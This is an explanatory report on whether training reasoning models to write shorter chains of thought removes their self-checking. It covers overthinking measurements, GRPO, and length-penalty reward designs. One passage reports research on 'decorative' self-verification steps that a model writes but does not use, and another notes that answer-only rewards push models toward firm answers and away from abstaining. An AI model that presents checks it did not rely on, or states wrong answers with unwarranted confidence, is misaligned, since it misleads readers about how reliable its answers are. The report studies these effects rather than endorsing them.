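# Does training reasoning models to think less remove their self-checking?

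## What does a reasoning model do when it checks its own work?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. While reasoning, a model often tests a result, returns to an earlier step or tries a second method. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers and researchers also train these models to reach their answers with less text, which this report calls efficiency training.

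### Tokens and the chain of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) describes how the model generates them. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. These steps repeat on the longer text until the software draws a special token that marks the end. The tokens generated before the final answer make up the chain of thought.

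Each new token depends on everything already written, so both mistakes and corrections affect what follows. The model cannot delete tokens, so to change course it has to add new ones that contradict or replace the earlier ones. This is why its corrections are visible in its text.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by inspecting the response. For example, the program can run unit tests on computer code, or compare the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question with the right one (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and gave each response a fixed reward if its answer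 was correct and 0 otherwise.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes the loop in detail for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the model that learned to reason through this training alone. Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each. A rule-based program scored every rollout on whether its final answer was correct, and added a format reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each rollout with the whole group of attempts at the same question:

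advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right and a right answer earns 1, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right rollouts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

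This reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one marker for whether the chain of thought is accurate and complete and another for whether the answer is correct, and the reward equals the second. Under standard GRPO, every token in a response shares the same advantage (*Learning from Own Solutions*, 2026), so a check that corrected the answer is reinforced no more than a check in the same response that added two small numbers for the fourth time. Checking becomes more common only if rollouts with checks reach correct answers more often than rollouts without them.

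Self-checking became more common when DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *Nature* version) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew steadily longer, with more verification and more exploration of alternatives, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The developers had not explicitly taught the model any of these habits.

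But training of this kind seems to amplify habits that a model already has. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to two small models with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already did some verification and backtracking, reached about 60% accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, which did very little of either, reached about 30%. Llama caught up once the researchers first trained it on examples that contained these behaviours, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong. Examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens left it at roughly 30 to 35%, so for this game and model size, extra text helped only when it contained the behaviours.

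### A worked trace

The invented trace below answers the question "What is 17 × 24?". It contains a slip, which the model catches.

| Step | Text in the chain of thought | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. | Forward reasoning |
| 2 | 340 + 58 = 398. | Forward reasoning, with an error (17 × 4 is not 58) |
| 3 | Wait, 398 should divide by 17. 17 × 23 = 391, which leaves 7, so it does not. | Checking |
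| 4 | Back to 17 × 4. That is 68. | Backtracking |
| 5 | 340 + 68 = 408. | Forward reasoning |
| 6 | Alternatively, 17 × 25 = 425, and 425 − 17 = 408. | Exploration |

Checking, or self-verification, means testing a result the model has already produced. In step 3, the model tests whether 398 meets a condition that any correct answer must meet. Backtracking means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point, as in step 4. Exploration means trying a different approach to the problem, whether or not the first one failed.

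Researchers usually have another language model apply such labels, and the results depend on the instructions it is given. The instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count only the test itself as verification. If the test fails and the model changes direction, the change counts as backtracking, while moving on to the next calculation counts as neither. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call a step a "recheck" if it tests an existing result and a "rethink" if it revises the strategy, so abandoning a plan and trying a new approach are both rethinks. Step 6 is hard to classify in their scheme because it uses a new method but has the effect of confirming 408, and they count re-computation as a recheck. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of checking in the same text, so comparing them is not very informative unless one knows how each did the labelling.

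### Checking phrases, working checks and right answers

When people say a model "checks its work", they may mean that it writes the words of a check, that it carries out a test that could change its answer, or that its final answer is right. One of these happens without the others more often than one might expect.

Words are the easiest sign of checking to count. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, lists tokens that researchers associate with reflection or a change of direction, such as "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" and "double-check". But the wording is a loose guide to what the model is doing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) classifies "Let me double-check" as self-checking but "I should double-check" as expressing uncertainty. A model can also check its work without saying so. Gandhi and colleagues noticed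 that late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A keyword count would show this as a loss of checking. In the trace above, the division makes step 3 a check, with or without the word "Wait".

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether checks change anything by marking each point where a chain of thought reaches a candidate answer and comparing each candidate with the next. They call the text between two candidates corrective if the answer changes from wrong to right, and confirmatory if it stays the same. The trace has the candidates 398, 408 and 408, so it contains one corrective passage and one confirmatory passage. In real chains of thought, the great majority of passages are confirmatory, which is a large part of the case for shortening them.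 However, a check that confirms a correct result may be working properly and have had nothing to correct.

A more troubling possibility is that a model writes out a sound check and then ignores it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested for this by making small random changes to the numbers in earlier steps, leaving the later check intact, and having the model answer from the altered chain. In one example the model followed the check and recovered the correct answer, but in another it ignored an equally correct check and answered wrongly.

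They used this idea to score every step. They alter the numbers in one step and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the preceding steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then average the sizes of the two changes. The second measurement can reveal the effect of a check that is redundant when the earlier steps are intact. It tests, for example, whether step 6 would still pull the answer back to 408 if steps 1 to 5 pointed to another number. They call steps with scores close to zero "decorative". They found such steps in models of every size they tested, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, although larger models generally had fewer. Some of these were self-verification steps. The method forces the model to answer immediately, and a model that kept writing might have noticed the discrepancy later, so a low score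 is weaker evidence about ordinary use than about the step itself.

Checking an answer doesn't guarantee that it is right, and a model can be right without checking. If the model had calculated 17 × 4 as 51, it would have reached 391, which is divisible by 17, so the check in step 3 would have passed a wrong answer. If it had got 68 the first time, it would have been right without any check. Steady accuracy after efficiency training therefore doesn't show that the model still checks its work, nor do fewer checks show that its answers got worse.

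### Firm, doubtful and withheld answers

Suppose the model skips step 3 and ends up with 398. It can write "The answer is 398," write "I get 398, but I have not verified the second product," or say that it has no answer it can vouch for. The model has failed at the arithmetic in all three cases, but only the first reply gives the reader no reason to redo the calculation.

The last reply is an abstention, which means the model declines to answer or says that it cannot. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and it can only be judged over many answers. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and 180 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If 120 are correct, it is overconfident. Researchers can take the confidence from the model's wording, from a percentage they ask it to state, or from the probability it assigns to the answer internally,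 and these measures can disagree. A model can also write "I'm not sure" several times while reasoning and then state its conclusion without expressing any doubt.

Rewards that depend only on the final answer do little to encourage either doubt or abstention. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* grades a set of multiple-choice science questions with a program that finds the chosen letter by matching text patterns and compares it with the key, so "B, certainly" and "B, though I am guessing" get the same reward as long as the patterns find the letter. Under the rule in *Tulu 3*, an abstention gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right gets a higher reward on average than abstaining. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude from two earlier studies that reinforcement learning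 reduces a model's tendency to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. That finding concerns reinforcement learning in general, without added pressure to be brief.

### Why length costs money and time

A model produces its tokens one after another, so a longer chain of thought keeps the user waiting longer. Each token also takes more computation as the chain grows, because the model refers back to all the earlier tokens through an operation called attention. Arora and Zanette point out that the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length, while the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length. Doubling a chain of thought therefore roughly quadruples the attention computation.

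Arora and Zanette tested a 7-billion-parameter model that used on average about 1,600 tokens on grade-school word problems, 4,000 on a standard set of harder mathematics problems and 13,000 on the 2024 AIME. When asked for the sum of 1 and 1, it wrote more than a page about the number line, set theory, the Python programming language and the axioms of arithmetic before it answered 2.

A page of reasoning on 1 + 1 is unnecessary. The usual remedy is a length penalty, a term in the training reward that favours shorter responses. But the penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so it does not distinguish step 3 of the trace, which saved the answer, from step 6, which repeated it. Does training a model to write shorter chains of thought remove the steps in which it checks its work and backtracks? And when the shortened model is wrong, does it state its answer firmly where it would earlier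 have expressed doubt or abstained? Most of the experiments on these questions use open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest systems, so their results may not hold for those systems.

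## Do reasoning models think longer than they need to?

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. The term goes back to *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a paper on models like o1 that Chen, Xu and colleagues published in December 2024. They located the first correct answer in each response and treated all the tokens after it as overthinking, according to *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025).

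Zhang and colleagues gave mostly easy questions to 14 open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Some of these, Alibaba's Qwen3 models, can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the same model can be compared in both modes. On questions such as 7 + 2, reasoning models took five to twenty times as long as models answering directly and were hardly more accurate. The largest Qwen3 model solved 97.4% of first-grade word problems without reasoning and 100% with it, writing 320 words instead of 47. On GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% and the length of its output from 118 words to 1,022. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the extra text on GSM8K brought no measurable gain.

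On simple reasoning tasks, a chain of thought helped models below about 4 to 8 billion parameters the most, and the gain mostly shrank towards zero in larger models. Text that is padding in a large model may therefore be useful in the small models that most experiments on efficiency training use.

### Finding where the useful reasoning ends

Researchers measure the redundancy in a chain of thought by looking for the earliest point at which the model could have stopped. A common method is to cut off a finished chain after each step and make the model give a trial answer immediately. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer after each cut.

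Researchers then mark one of two steps. The first-match step is the earliest whose trial answer matches the model's final answer. The first-correct step is the earliest whose trial answer is right, so finding it requires the answer key. Some efficiency training also penalises the tokens after the first correct answer.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, used the first match. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Llama-Nemotron model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models answered questions from five benchmarks, covering two years of the AIME, other competition mathematics, olympiad problems and graduate-level science. Depending on the model, 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first-match step. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest model, the share was over half.

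The first-match step and the first-correct step are the same when the final answer is right, but they can be far apart when it is wrong. Suppose a model works on 17 × 24, which is 408, in four steps of equal length, and gives its last trial answer as its final answer. The table shows four possible cases.

| Trial answers after steps 1 to 4 | Steps wasted, counting from the first match | Steps wasted, counting from the first correct answer |
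|---|---|---|
| 398, 408, 408, 408 | 2 | 2 |
| 398, 398, 398, 398 | 3 | 0 |
| 408, 408, 398, 398 | 1 | 3 |
| 408, 398, 408, 408 | 3 | 3 |

If the model answers 398 throughout, the first-match measure counts three steps as wasted, although the model may have used them to look for its error. The first-correct measure counts none as wasted, because Caldarella and colleagues treat a chain that never reaches the right answer as needing its full length. If the model drops 408 and then recovers it, as in the last row, both measures count the recovery as waste because they depend only on when an answer first appears.

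*The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses a procedure that looks for the earliest passage containing the model's final answer, but describes this as the point where the model first reaches the correct response. The two are the same only when the final answer is correct, and many of the chains behind the 41 to 52% figure ended in a wrong answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, three of the models that Min and colleagues tested were right 58%, 64% and 82% of the time, so the redundant share includes a good deal of text in which a model had a wrong answer and failed to correct it.

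### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Reasoning past the first correct answer can also do damage. Caldarella and colleagues call it verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, and harmful overthinking if the model was right at some step but ends up wrong. They measured both by testing every step of each chain. The results for two models working on text alone were:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy at full length | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct step | Harmful overthinking |
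|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Most of their experiments used models that take images as well as text. Harmful overthinking was rarer in these models on easy material, at 3.9 to 7.8% on a set of diagram questions. But on a harder visual mathematics benchmark, one model would have gained 23.3 points by stopping at its first correct step.

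No model could reach the accuracies in the third column by itself, because finding the first correct step requires the answer key. These accuracies also include lucky guesses. Qwen3 averaged about 125 steps on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that wavered between options would probably land on the right one at some step. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't be the main explanation, since it should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. In the models that take images, they found the opposite, with 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on open ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the models were merely guessing among options, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that a model works through several candidate answers and reaches the right one along the way with no particular reason to prefer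 it.

They also had a judge model compare the last correct step with the end of the chain in 4,842 harmful cases, all involving images. The usual cause was faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic errors were never the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase by its own explanation.

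A simple way of shortening the reasoning made this problem worse. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models as soon as the trial answer had stayed the same for five steps, which cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A likely reason is that some chains leave the right answer and later return to it, and the early stop ends them before they return.

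### What the extra reasoning consists of

How much of this surplus is checking? Zhang and colleagues examined chains from four larger open models, with 30 to 235 billion parameters. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each chain into "sub-thoughts", passages that each arrive at an answer, and to label how each one related to what came before, with labels such as verification, correction, backtracking and branching to a new approach. They then drew a graph for each chain, with the distinct answers as points and the labelled relations as links, and combined the graphs of similar questions.

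In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the correct answer was usually the last one the model tried, and the model then verified it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues call this over-verification. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the four, also verified too much, but its main problem was exploring too much. It tried many alternatives, any of which might be correct, and sometimes abandoned a right answer.

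Zhang and colleagues therefore define overthinking as starting when one more sub-thought improves accuracy by less than a chosen threshold. On a set of date-arithmetic questions, this happened after the eighth sub-thought for both Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B. When made to answer at that point, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the exploring model, was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 52.9% when it reasoned to its natural end. Qwen3-32B, which over-verified, gained much less from stopping early (84.8% against 83.8%), so continuing mostly wasted time.

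But they found the eighth sub-thought by looking at the accuracy curve, which a model answering a new question doesn't have. They also tried stopping after two self-verifications in a row, which needs no answer key. Under this rule, Qwen3-235B-A22B still did better than at full length, with 62.2% accuracy. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 68.9%, while its average length fell from about 4,000 words to 1,874. Waiting for a third verification brought its accuracy back up to 80.2% at 2,463 words. So even in a model that verifies too much, two verifications in a row were poor evidence that the reasoning was finished.

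### How often a check changes the answer

The most direct evidence that checking is wasteful comes from Kang and colleagues, who compared successive candidate answers in 3,427 responses from each of eight models to mathematics questions. Over 90% of the passages between candidates did not change the answer, and those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters, so this is one of the few results here that extends to very large systems.

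Reasoning after the first candidate answer took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also did more of this reflection on the easier benchmarks than on the harder ones, the reverse of what one would want.

However, the passages that left the answer unchanged include those in which a wrong answer stayed wrong. In these, the model may have checked its answer and missed the error. A low correction rate can therefore also mean that the checks worked poorly, which calls for better checks rather than fewer.

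Long and colleagues examined checks on intermediate results, which happen throughout the chain, not only after a candidate answer. In the models they studied, steps in which the model commented on or revised its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the chain. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of those steps were rechecks, and 85 to 95% of the rechecks found no error. GPT-5 assigned these labels. They also collected rechecks from a different set of competition problems, keeping only cases that GPT-5 could classify clearly. About 70% of these were unnecessary, and 30% had found or corrected an error. The two results differ too much for the exact share to carry much weight, but in both sets most rechecks confirmed what the model already had.

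### The hindsight objection

The main objection to all these measurements is that they rely on how the chain turned out, which is not yet known when the model decides whether to check. A check that changed nothing may still have been worth making, because the model could have made a mistake.

Suppose a model produces 100 answers, 90 of them right, and checks each one once. The checks catch half the errors and never overturn a right answer.

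| Answer before the check | What the check does | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Confirms it | 90 |
| Wrong | Finds the error, and the model corrects it | 5 |
| Wrong | Misses the error | 5 |

Of the 100 checks, 95 changed nothing, and Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues report similar shares. Yet checking raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. If each check uses 500 tokens, the model used 50,000 tokens to correct five answers, or 10,000 per correction. That may be worthwhile for a medical dose but not for a crossword clue. An analyst with the answer key could delete the 95 checks that changed nothing without losing accuracy, but a model that can't tell which checks will matter has to run all 100 to be sure of making all five corrections.

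The example favors checking because it assumes that checks never do harm. If checks also led the model to abandon 5 of its 90 right answers, about one in 18, the gain would vanish. The results on harmful overthinking suggest that this risk is real, although they cover all later reasoning, not just checks.

Real chains also contain repeated checks. A sample of 100 responses that Kang and colleagues used to test their method contained 426 candidate answers, so an average response had a little over three passages between candidates. Suppose the model in the example checked each answer three times, and only the first check ever found an error. Then 5 of 300 checks, or 1.7%, would be corrective, and accuracy would still rise by five points. A correction rate below 2% per check is therefore compatible with a useful gain per answer. But the other 200 checks would have been unnecessary, so the objection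 is a stronger argument for a first check than for a third. How much stronger depends on the model, given the effect of a third verification on Qwen3-32B.

Experiments that remove checks without access to the correct answer support the objection, though the losses are smaller than in the example. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model was starting a recheck, and each time they inserted the sentence "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." On five mathematics benchmarks, three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters wrote 11 to 13% less and lost 1.4 to 2.5 points of accuracy on average. The models sometimes started checking again despite the inserted sentence, so stopping every recheck might have lowered accuracy further.

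Min and colleagues tested the objection by checking where two common stopping rules would have cut off finished chains. A rule that stops when the model assigns a probability above 0.95 to its trial answer would have stopped on a wrong answer 44% of the time. A rule that waits for three identical trial answers in a row would have done so 64% of the time. Some of those chains ended wrongly anyway, but the full chain reached the right answer in 42% of the wrong stops under the confidence rule and 55% under the repetition rule. Stopping in those cases would have been underthinking, which means ending before the reasoning that would have produced a correct answer, so an answer that looks settled may be an error the model has not yet noticed.

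A model could avoid many of these checks, and still correct most of the errors it corrects now, if it had some sign beforehand of where errors are likely. Suppose that 60 of the 100 answers in the example are to easy questions and contain one error, while the other 40 contain nine. Checking only those 40 would correct 4.5 errors on average instead of 5, and save 60% of the checking tokens. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easier questions, which suggests that they now check more where errors are less likely and that there is room for savings of this kind. A check that confirms an answer may also make the model more confident in it, whether or not it is right, and these counts leave out that effect.

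Min and colleagues built their own stopping rule, which waits until the steps start repeating earlier ones and then stops if the trial answer is both confident and stable. A fallback stops chains that keep repeating themselves late in the reasoning. Across their five models, the rule saved 26.2% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy on average, while 41 to 52% of the tokens came after the first match. Part of the saving came from the fallback, which mostly cut off chains that would also have ended wrongly at full length. So on these models, a rule without the answer key could remove somewhat more than half of what looked redundant in hindsight without lowering average accuracy.

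## How does training make a chain of thought shorter?

Efficiency training changes the model so that it writes less, whereas the stopping rules in the previous section cut off a chain that the model would have continued. Most of this training uses the same reinforcement learning loop that made the chains long, but scores each rollout on length as well as correctness.

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare cutting a model off with training it to be efficient, using a puzzle that asks for the fewest miles a woman can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. When they cut the model off at 2,000 reasoning tokens, it had spent 453 on understanding the question and 991 on checking, and it gave the wrong answer, 40. After efficiency training, it spent 166 and 324 tokens on these activities and reached the right answer, 36, in about 1,400 tokens. They chose this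 example themselves, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

### Four rewards for shorter answers

For each rollout, let c be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let n be the length of the response in tokens.

**Standardised length.** Arora and Zanette multiply correctness by a factor that falls as the response gets longer:

reward = c × (1 − α × σ(z)), with z = (n − m) ÷ s

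Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct rollouts for the same question, so z is the number of standard deviations a response's length is above or below that mean. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for a response of average length. The constant α, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer gets 0 and a right answer gets more than 1 − α, so even the longest right answer scores higher than any wrong one. Because each question has its own m and s, the reward does not penalise a 10,000-token answer to a hard question just because easy questions take 500.

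**Position in the group.** Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the technical report on one of its models, adds a separate length term to the reward for correctness:

λ = 0.5 − (n − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

reward = c + w × λ if the answer is right

reward = c + w × (λ or 0, whichever is smaller) if the answer is wrong

"Shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group, right or wrong, and w is a weight. λ falls linearly with length, from 0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. One extremely long rollout therefore moves λ close to 0.5 for all the others, so the differences in length among them barely affect the reward. A wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short, but it loses reward if its length is in the upper half of the range. If all the rollouts have the same length, the length term is 0.

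**Distance from a target.** Asking a model to be brief does not reliably work. Arora and Zanette found that distilled reasoning models, which learn from the output of a larger model, could not follow instructions to answer in fewer than a given number of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow them. They added the instruction "Think for T tokens" to each question, with T drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

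reward = c − β × |T − n|

The last factor is how far the actual length is from the target, in either direction. With β set to 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. A wrong answer of exactly the requested length can therefore score higher than a right answer that is far from it. If the target is 100 tokens, a right answer of 4,000 tokens scores −0.17, while a wrong one of 100 tokens scores 0.

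**Hard limit.** Hou and colleagues keep the reward for correctness and add a cut-off at L tokens:

reward = 1 if a right answer appears within the first L tokens, and 0 otherwise

They also state the limit in the prompt. A right answer that comes after the limit counts as wrong, because the program never receives it.

### One group of rollouts under all four rewards

The table shows rewards for four invented rollouts for one question. Two are 1,000 tokens long and two are 3,000, and one of each length is wrong. The table uses α = 0.2, w = 0.2, a target of 1,500 tokens and a hard limit of 2,000. The first reward column has no length pressure.

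| Rollout | Correctness only | Standardised length | Position in the group | Distance from target | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, right | 1 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 3,000 tokens, right | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3,000 tokens, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.45 | 0 |

In the standardised design, the two correct rollouts have a mean length of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, so z is −1 for the short one and +1 for the long one. This makes σ(z) 0.27 and 0.73, and multiplying by 0.2 gives penalties of about 0.05 and 0.15.

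The effect of training depends on how each reward compares with the others in the group. Under the first three designs, the long right answer scores well above the group's mean, so training makes it more probable, though less so than the short right answer. Under the hard limit, it scores 0 against a mean of 0.25, so training makes it less probable, just as it does the two wrong answers. If the response was long because the model found and corrected an error, the hard limit discourages the correction along with the rest of the response.

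The designs also differ on questions that the model always gets wrong. If the two right rollouts are removed, the standardised design and the hard limit give both wrong ones 0, so the question has no effect on training. The Kimi reward gives 0 to the short wrong answer and −0.10 to the long one. The short one is then above the group's mean, so training makes it more probable. Although this reward never gives a bonus for a short wrong answer, it can still teach a model to give shorter wrong answers to questions it cannot solve. The target design has a similar effect, since it favours whichever wrong answer is closer to the requested length.

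### Which rewards keep pressing for shorter answers

Responses get shorter during training. Whether the pressure to shorten them then stops depends on what the reward compares their length with. The next table shows how much more reward the shorter of two right answers gets than the longer one as both shrink. The settings are the same as before, and the group again includes wrong answers of the same two lengths.

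| Lengths of the two right answers | Standardised length | Position in the group | Distance from target (1,500) | Hard limit (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 3,000 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 500 and 1,500 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 100 and 300 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0 |

The two designs that compare a response with the rest of its group give the shorter answer the same advantage at every scale, so the reward per deleted token rises as the answers shrink. The standardised design gives a reward of 0.09 for saving 2,000 tokens in the first row and for saving only 200 in the last. The pressure to shorten continues as long as the lengths within a group vary, which they nearly always do in sampled responses. The correctness reward limits this pressure, since a model that shortens its answers until they are wrong loses far more than it gains.

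Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, this process in the limit leads the model to give the shortest correct answer to every question. The proof assumes that the model can learn any probabilities over a fixed list of possible responses, and that the list contains at least one correct response to each question. It also treats the length penalty as a fixed function, whereas in practice the mean and standard deviation it uses come from the model's own rollouts and change during training. The proof is useful mainly for showing which responses the reward favours. The shortest correct response to 17 × 24 is probably "408" with no working, which a model can give reliably only if it can do the multiplication without writing anything down.

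A target works differently, because a response can be too short. Once responses drop below 1,500 tokens in the example, the reward favours the longer one, and Aggarwal and Welleck point out that their reward pushes the model to the requested length even when fewer tokens would do. They also trained a variant that treats the target as a maximum:

reward = c × (β × (T − n) + 0.5), with the bracket kept between 0 and 1

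A correct response at the maximum length earns 0.5, and shorter ones earn more. If β is 0.0003 here too, the reward rises until the response is about 1,700 tokens under the maximum, so with a maximum of 1,500 tokens it would keep rising however short the response became. The reward gained per token cut stays the same as responses shrink, whereas it grows in the designs that depend on the group.

The hard limit stops pushing the model to write less once nearly all rollouts fit under it. It applies only during training, so the model can still exceed it afterwards, depending largely on how difficult the questions are. Hou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Its average length fell from 5,560 to 2,709 tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems, and from 15,484 to 8,301, about twice the limit, on the 2024 AIME.

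A strict limit also has a problem at the start of training. If the model usually needs 10,000 tokens and the limit is 2,000, almost every rollout scores 0 and there is little to learn from. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. At the end of each stage they picked the version of the model with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on two earlier years of the AIME. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

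| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The first model had learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, while the other two had already gone through reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning tends to make an imitation-trained model more accurate, which can hide the accuracy lost by shortening its chain of thought. The drops of 2.5 and 3.2 points in the other two models are a better guide to that loss. QwQ-32B is also larger than most models in this field.

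After the last stage, the three models averaged between 5,301 and 7,631 tokens on the hardest benchmark, the 2024 AIME, far above the 2,000-token limit. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the training left the capacity for long reasoning intact. A less encouraging explanation is that the reward had little effect on such questions. If a question needs more than 2,000 tokens, every rollout scores 0, and a group with identical scores has no effect on training. The explanations could both be true, but the second implies that the result depends on the limit and the training questions, and that a group-based penalty might not spare hard questions in the same way.

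### When the strength of the penalty stops mattering

Adding a length term to the reward changes which questions affect training. If the reward depends only on correctness, a question that the model always answers correctly has no effect. With a group-based length term, the model's answers to that question still earn different rewards, but only because their lengths differ, so easy questions train the model to be brief.

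How strong these lessons are depends on a detail of the algorithm. GRPO, described in the first section, divides each rollout's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation. Arora and Zanette work out what this does when every rollout is right. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α ÷ √12, so the shortest response has an advantage of

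(1 − (1 − α/2)) ÷ (α ÷ √12) = √3, or about 1.73

The constant α cancels out, so the shortest answer to an easy question would get the same advantage whether a developer set α to 0.01 or 0.4. That advantage, 1.73, is also what a right answer got in the earlier example where only 4 of 16 rollouts were right, so the algorithm would reinforce saving tokens on an easy question as strongly as solving a hard one.

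Arora and Zanette tried this version with α = 0.05. Response length fell quickly, and accuracy fell sharply with it. They therefore left out the division and only subtracted the mean reward of the other rollouts, which keeps the pressure proportional to α. The Kimi Team's algorithm also subtracts the mean without dividing. The same penalty can therefore apply very different pressure depending on the training algorithm.

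### The experiment of Arora and Zanette

Arora and Zanette's set-up is a useful reference for later experiments because the reward is simple and the models are public. They started from two open models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They trained them on 3,200 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, all with numerical answers that a program could check. At each step the model wrote 8 responses to each of 32 problems, so 100 steps covered every problem once and produced about 25,600 responses. A run took around 20 hours on four to eight graphics processors, which is very little compared with the training that produces a reasoning model.

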